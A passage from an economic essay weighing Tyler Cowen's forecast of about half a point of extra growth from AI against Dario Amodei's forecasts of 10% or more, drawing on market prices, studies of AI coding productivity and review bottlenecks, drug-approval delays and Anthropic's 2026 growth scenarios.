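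In 2023 the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish used this reasoning to argue that investors did not expect transformative AI soon. They added that fear of extinction should also raise interest rates, because people would see less point in saving. Cowen told Patel in 2024 that real interest rates and share prices looked "startlingly normal". In February 2025 he wrote that market prices still didn't reflect an expectation of very rapid transformation, although traders knew about AI. Ten-year inflation-protected government bonds then paid about 2% above inflation, roughly half what they paid at the height of the dot-com boom.

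Short-term interest rates in 2026 gave no sign of a boom either. The Federal Reserve kept its policy rate at 3.50% to 3.75% in July, when inflation was 3.7%, so the real rate was close to zero. Li reports that traders expected the policy rate to reach about 4.25% by mid-2027, but inflation was so far above the Fed's 2% goal that it could explain this expectation without faster growth. The Fed sets this rate for current conditions, so it is a poor guide to growth in the 2030s.

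The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, rose from about 6,000 when Cowen published his post to 7,694 in early November 2026, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *U.S. Nonfarm Productivity Jumped 3.6%, Well Above Forecasts* (2026). That 28% gain over 21 months is strong, but the index also rose by more than 20% in both 2023 and 2024.

It's hard to infer a growth forecast from share prices. Faster growth should raise profits, but higher interest rates make future profits worth less today, and investors can bid up AI companies without expecting the rest of the economy to speed up. Cowen also told Patel that private investors may now capture much of the value of new companies before the public can buy shares. If so, share prices could stay normal while AI created enormous wealth, which weakens his use of them as evidence.

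By 2026 Cowen was challenging people who worry about AI risk to turn their predictions into investments. Yglesias answered in September that the advice he had heard from them was mostly optimistic. They had told him to buy shares in the chipmaker Nvidia, which paid off, and to take a job at Anthropic for the stock, which he didn't do. Some recommend options that pay only if the whole stock market rises sharply. The worriers think AI will become transformative and might then cause human extinction, and the first prediction matters more to an investor. Yglesias predicted that Cowen would not be satisfied with this answer, and conceded that it was "a little embarrassing" for the worriers to sound so much like the optimists.

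The Nvidia example counts against Cowen because it suggests that the market underestimated demand for AI. But Yglesias picked this one successful tip in hindsight, and Nvidia can profit greatly from data centres even if AI does little for growth elsewhere.

### Programming as a test case

If bottlenecks matter even in programming, they should matter more in most other work. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They used records of when each developer used AI to compare those who adopted a tool with similar developers who had not, before and after adoption. They measured coding activity by the number of saved changes to code, and final output by the number of releases, the versions published for users. Each row below includes the effect of the tools in the rows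 above it.

| Tools adopted | Rise in coding activity | Rise in releases |
|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete | 40% | 10% |
| Agents that work alongside the developer | 140% | 20% |
| Agents that work on their own | 180% | 30% |

They also estimated how easily AI's work can replace the human work that follows it, such as reviewing code and fitting it into a larger program. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is zero if neither input can replace the other. The estimate was 0.25, compared with 0.5 in Jones's two-task example of weak links, so human work was a tighter limit in software than in his example.

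MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* notes that app stores received more releases but that downloads and user reviews did not rise to match. Many of the additional apps may have been poor, or people may not have had time to find and try them. However, app stores leave out the software that companies write for themselves, which could provide much of the benefit.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a single software company. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told engineers to double their output of pull requests within a year. A pull request is a proposed change that colleagues normally check before adding it to the shared code. The company paid for unlimited use of AI tools. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

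Output per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3, or 2.09 times, though AI probably didn't cause all of that increase. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with that of coworkers in the same months, which gave a more cautious estimate of 1.46 times. Two stricter methods give average gains of only about 14% and 18%, neither clearly different from zero, but He and colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows with use. The gain was about 12% when a developer first adopted AI and grew over the following months.

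Monthly spending on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, rose from $42 to $856 per developer between July 2025 and April 2026, while pull requests per developer grew by a factor of about 1.7. The company's AI spending per pull request rose more than tenfold, so Anthropic's revenue from this customer grew far more than the customer's output did.

AI raised output less in older code, much as old equipment held back the gains from electricity in David's account. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in codebases the company had started since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, and the 12% estimate was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The newer codebases also used more modern programming languages and tools, so age may not fully explain the difference.

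Review became the bottleneck. Pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers rose by half, so each reviewer had twice as many to check. Within months the company had moved much of the checking to AI. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%. Human reviewers also commented on a smaller share of the changes. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which suggests that quality didn't collapse, but this measure could miss subtle faults and code that will be hard to maintain.

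Chen and Stratton's *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (2026) examined 718 other firms and found that the gains from coding agents did not fully carry through to software output. Reviews took longer, and more changes needed revision. Frey expects this to be common wherever somebody has to answer for the result, because checking AI's work takes up some of the time it saves. Frey cites a METR trial from early 2025 in which experienced developers were 19% slower with AI. The developers at He and colleagues' company became faster over the following year. The settings differed, but the contrast suggests that the time needed for checking can fall.

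The review bottleneck looks temporary. Each new generation of tools in Demirer and colleagues' study brought more releases, and MIT Sloan reports that the researchers expect better AI to ease the bottlenecks. The lack of extra downloads may last longer, because better code doesn't give people more time to try new apps.

Amodei expects intelligence to find ways around obstacles. The company in He and colleagues' paper got around its code review bottleneck in less than a year by having AI review the code. But unlike a drug company waiting for FDA approval, it didn't need anyone's permission to do so.

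## Forecasts and statements since 2025

Cowen has kept his estimate of half a percentage point since February 2025, although AI has improved a great deal in that time. Amodei has become bolder about growth and now gives figures of 10% or more for rich countries. But he also says more than he did in 2024 about how long organisations take to adopt a new technology.

### Cowen's half a point

In March 2025, Cowen repeated his estimate that AI would add about half a percentage point to growth in a podcast interview with Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders. He put his upper bound at 5% growth and called the forecasts of 20% and 30% that he often heard "absurd" (Conversations with Tyler, *Jack Clark on AI's Uneven Impact (Ep. 242)*, 2025). In January 2026, half a point was still his central forecast, though he accepted that a full point was possible (TBPN Digest, *AI won't move the GDP needle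 as fast as hoped*, 2026). He gave the same figures, about 2% growth without AI and 2.5% with it, at the Sana AI Summit in New York on 21 May, according to the organisers' description reproduced in New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026).

Cowen gave his fullest explanation in a 2026 interview on *Strange Loop*, a podcast from the software company Sana. The host, Joel Hellermark, asked what would persuade him to raise the estimate to two points or more. Cowen said he would raise it immediately if he saw inefficient institutions "leaping on the AI bandwagon", but he thinks this highly unlikely. A better model would not change his mind, because he doesn't think the quality of AI is what limits growth.

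Cowen's precedent for his estimate is the period from 1995 to 1998, when he says better software and inventory management raised American productivity growth by about half a percentage point. He agrees that AI is far better than the technology of the 1990s, but thinks slow human adoption will hold the gain to about the same size. That figure may be too low. In the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026), the economist Diane Coyle credits the spread of broadband with about one percentage point of growth in the late 1990s. If a weaker technology achieved that with much the same institutions, Cowen needs to explain why AI would achieve only half as much.

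Cowen has also been inconsistent about what half a point of extra growth would do for the federal budget. According to TBPN Digest, he said in January that a full point would cover the cost of American debt, while half a point would leave the country on a knife's edge. On *Strange Loop*, he said that growth of 2.5% would be enough to fix the deficit.

Cowen's estimate is low even though he thinks highly of the models. He told Hellermark that he had moved two-thirds of his effort from writing to podcasts, talks and mentoring, because he expects that he won't be able to compete with AI on quality for much longer. He also thinks AI already brings large benefits that GDP doesn't measure. For example, an employee who finishes a four-hour memo in ten minutes may take the rest of the time off.

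### Can growth of 2.5% transform the world?

Cowen tells people that in 30 years they will look back on two completely different worlds, one before AI and one after it. His growth estimate looks small beside that claim. If the economy grows by 2.5% a year instead of 2%, its relative size after 30 years is:

(1.025 / 1.02)³⁰ ≈ 1.16

If AI raised annual growth from the usual 2% to 2.5%, the economy would grow by 110% over 30 years instead of 81%, so most of that growth would happen without AI. The economy would be 16% larger than without AI after 30 years, and 22% larger after 40. At 2% growth, the country would reach the same 30-year level of output about seven years later.

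Cowen answers that growth rates measure new things poorly. If somebody invents a cure for pancreatic cancer, its price falls from infinity to some finite sum, and he sees no sensible way to turn that into a rate of change. He compares the coming decades with the years from 1895 to 1925, when each year felt fairly normal but people at the end lived in a different world. He adds that the US often grew by less than 1% a year in that era. This is probably too low as an average, because the roughly 2% growth per person that he relies on elsewhere covers the same decades. But the comparison still works, since electric light and the car spread widely while growth was ordinary.

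The world could be transformed even with 2.5% growth, so GDP is weak evidence of whether Cowen or Amodei is right about medicine. Cowen expects people to cure "basically everything that kills people" over about 40 years. Amodei hopes for most of this within 5 to 10 years of powerful AI. Death rates from cancer and heart disease would test that difference much better than growth figures, although they would also reflect progress unrelated to AI. In January Cowen was already optimistic about both diseases over 40 years, whether or not anyone builds artificial general intelligence.

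Cowen expects medicine to take decades because somebody has to test the ideas. He doubts that simulations can replace experiments in most sciences within 20 or 30 years, and thinks millions of people will find work running experiments for AI. He also suspects that physicists trying to unite quantum mechanics with gravity lack data more than intelligence, which is close to Amodei's own example from particle physics. He thinks health care could grow to 30% or 40% of GDP. Many of AI's most valuable uses would then be in what he considers the most bottlenecked part of the economy, which would hold down measured growth.

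### Amodei's growth figures

Amodei's essay contained no growth forecast for rich countries. In an August 2025 interview, John Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe, said Amodei had talked about growth of 10% a year. Amodei did not dispute the number. He said he would accept 9% instead of 10% if the slower growth provided "insurance" against AI's dangers, according to the excerpt in *A Cheeky Pint with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2025).

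Amodei was more explicit in a New York Times interview with Ross Douthat on 12 February 2026, transcribed in StationLM's *Anthropic's Chief on A.I* (2026). He said he could see AI bringing growth in the developed world to "something like 10 or 15 percent", then said "Five, 10, 15" and added that there was no science of calculating such numbers. He reasoned from revenue, which was growing tenfold a year at Anthropic and, he suspected, at a similar rate across the industry. If AI companies reached a trillion dollars a year in an economy of 20 or 30 trillion, he said, they must be raising growth by a few per cent.

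Amodei's revenue argument doesn't get him to 10% growth. A trillion dollars of revenue is about 3% of a $30 trillion economy, and the industry would take more than one year to reach it. Growth of 10% requires about $3 trillion of extra output in the first year and more in each later year. Revenue is also a poor guide to output. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* that the economist Ben Moll thinks AI insiders predict explosive growth because they extrapolate from their own industry to the whole economy. Amodei's argument is a clear example of this extrapolation.

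In the same month Amodei told Dwarkesh Patel that growth might reach 10% to 20% a year, and said that he had written this in "Machines of Loving Grace". The essay gives 20% only for developing countries, as a dream scenario. He also worried that growth could reach 50% in Silicon Valley and places socially connected to it, but barely change elsewhere. National growth would then look modest. If a region producing 5% of American output grew by 50% in a year while the rest grew by 2%, national output would grow by 4.4%.

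### Amodei on adoption and drug approval

Amodei also moved closer to Cowen in his interview with Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Patel suggested that slow diffusion was "cope", an excuse people make when the models can't do something. He argued that a company should find an AI easier to take on than a new employee, since the AI can read the company's files in minutes and the company can copy one that has already proved itself. Amodei replied that diffusion was real. Even a programming tool that one developer can install immediately has to pass legal and security checks at a large company, and managers have to justify the cost and plan how thousands of staff will use it. He expects AI to spread faster than any earlier technology, "but not infinitely fast".

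Amodei expects much shorter delays than Cowen does. He had a hunch, which he put at about 50/50, that powerful AI would arrive within one to three years. He thought trillions of dollars in revenue would follow a year or two later, or five at most.

Amodei limits Anthropic's spending because of uncertainty about timing. The company has to order computing capacity a year or two ahead. He said that if it bought enough to serve $1 trillion of annual revenue and got only $800 billion, nothing could save it from bankruptcy. Patel objected that such caution would also suit someone who thought the big gains were ten years away. Amodei rejected that reading, but the possibility of even a one-year delay affects his plans.

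Amodei also applied a bottleneck argument to his own industry. He guessed that AI coding tools were speeding up progress at AI companies by 15% to 20%, compared with 5% six months earlier. He cited Amdahl's law, the rule in computing that the parts of a job you can't speed up limit how much faster the whole job gets. A company would get a 20% gain by making one-sixth of its work instantaneous and leaving the rest unchanged. Amodei expects the gain to keep rising as AI takes over more of the remaining work.

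Amodei says that large companies adopted Claude Code much faster than Anthropic's earlier, plainer product, and that some took shortcuts in their usual purchasing process to get it. He is describing his own company's customers, but his account suggests that a better product can speed up adoption, which counts against Cowen's claim that the quality of AI isn't the bottleneck. If better products also speed up adoption in hospitals and government offices, Cowen should raise his estimate as the models improve.

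On medicine, Amodei now shares Cowen's main worry. He expects AI to speed up drug discovery so much that the approval pipeline "will get jammed up". He wants simpler rules for drugs that clearly work.

Still, he doesn't think regulation will stop the benefits in rich countries. He says regulators find it hard to block a product that is clearly the best available and can make a lot of money. His evidence is that the US kept selling advanced chips to China, although he thought the case for controls was clear and had support in both parties. But the chip companies were resisting new restrictions, while a drug company has to meet existing requirements that stay in place if Congress does nothing. Amodei's essay also lists nuclear power as a technology that regulation held back.

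The Food and Drug Administration has shown that it can change some of its procedures. In June 2025 it announced vouchers meant to cut its review of selected drugs from the usual ten to twelve months to one or two. However, this review comes after the human trials, which take years, so a voucher saves less than a year.

Rentosertib, a lung drug that Insilico Medicine developed with AI, shows how much testing a drug still needs after its discovery. Zuojun Xu and colleagues (2025) gave it or a placebo to 71 patients for 12 weeks. Lung capacity rose on average among patients on the highest dose and fell slightly among those on the placebo. The result is promising, but the trial was too small and short to settle whether the drug works, and larger trials take longer.

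Amodei worries more about poor countries, where markets often don't work well. He points out that people are still trying to eradicate polio decades after scientists invented a vaccine. Cowen makes the same point with his example of clean water in sub-Saharan Africa.

### Forecasts between Cowen and Amodei

Clark co-founded Amodei's company, but his growth forecast is closer to Cowen's. In the March 2025 conversation, he predicted US economic growth of 3% to 5% in ten years' time. He thought the fastest-growing part of the economy would start small, while large sectors such as health care would change slowly. He also expected AI to have trouble whenever it had to work in the physical world. He had just read a paper in which robots with human-like hands succeeded only 60% of the time.

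Clark and Cowen disagreed about where resistance to AI would come from. Cowen expected most of the US government to be among the last places to use advanced AI. Clark thought government might move faster because politicians want growth and efficiency. He thought some of the strongest resistance could come from large, established companies, and he saw a high chance of a political movement to preserve jobs "in bureaucratic amber". He admitted that he had repeatedly underestimated AI progress and might be doing so again. Nolan reports that in September 2026 Clark still expected AI to spread through the economy "more slowly" than most people assume.

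Anthropic's economists estimated that the models available at the time could add 1.8 percentage points to annual labour productivity growth, according to TIME. That is more than three times Cowen's figure, even without any improvement in the models. But the economists assumed that AI would spread fully through the economy within ten years, which Cowen doubts.

Cowen's number is close to the consensus. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed academic economists, staff at AI companies, policy researchers, the general public and forecasters with unusually accurate records. The median forecast in all five groups was 2.5% annual growth, compared with about 2% in official and private forecasts.

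Karger and colleagues also asked about a scenario of rapid progress in which, by 2030, AI outperforms people at most mental and physical tasks, does years of research in months or even days, and is as cheap and reliable as a person. Economists still expected growth of only 3.5%, though they were much less certain. The experts' disagreement came more from different views about the economic effects of very capable AI than from different views about how fast AI would improve. Cowen and Amodei also disagree more about AI's economic effects than about its speed of improvement. The survey doesn't show that Cowen is right, however, because many of the economists relied on the same historical record as he does.

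The baseline of 4% to 5% from Moll and Imas also falls between Cowen's and Amodei's figures, though they say it isn't a forecast.

### Anthropic's three scenarios

In September 2026, Anthropic published *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026). Its scenarios cover nearly the whole range between Cowen's and Amodei's positions, but the paper assigns them no probabilities. The model starts by multiplying the share of the economy's work that AI can do by the share of that work for which people use it.

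| Scenario for 2030 | Work AI can do | Share of it done with AI | Work affected | GDP growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 20% | 20% | 4% | 2.4% |
| Substantial | 30% | 40% | 12% | 5.4% |
| Extreme | 50% | 60% | 30% | 15.4% |

The scenarios also differ in how much AI improves each task, from about 35% in the modest case to more than double in the extreme one. Without AI, growth would be 2%. The modest scenario therefore adds slightly less than Cowen's half a point, while growth in the extreme one slightly exceeds the 15% that Amodei mentioned to Douthat. In the extreme scenario, AI makes the economy 32% larger by 2030, twice the gain Cowen's estimate implies over 30 years.

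The table also shows how much adoption matters. If AI became as capable as in the extreme scenario but people used it as little as in the modest one, it would affect 10% of all work (20% of 50%), slightly less than in the substantial scenario. Cowen expects roughly this combination of very capable AI and slow adoption.

The extreme scenario also differs from the future Amodei described in his essay. Faster discovery adds very little to growth in this model, because physical tasks slow research. Even in the extreme case, AI raises the stock of ideas by only 0.6% by 2030. Nearly all the growth comes from automating existing office work and investing in more equipment. Korinek and colleagues say they probably underestimate the effect on research, partly because they leave out some of the ways research and automation reinforce each other.

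Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* (2026) adds that the extreme scenario would probably require both AI that can improve itself and rapid adoption. Some economists who reviewed the work thought this scenario was closer to a thought experiment, while others thought the modest scenario understated effects that were already visible. Federal Reserve staff see little sign of such effects in productivity so far. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude that the recent improvement in productivity probably reflects factors that predate the spread of generative AI.

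Anton Korinek expects the next year or two to show how quickly AI is improving and spreading, according to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026). Growth figures may take longer to show this, because almost all of the difference between the model's three scenarios appears after 2027 and an unrelated economic shock could hide the early signs.
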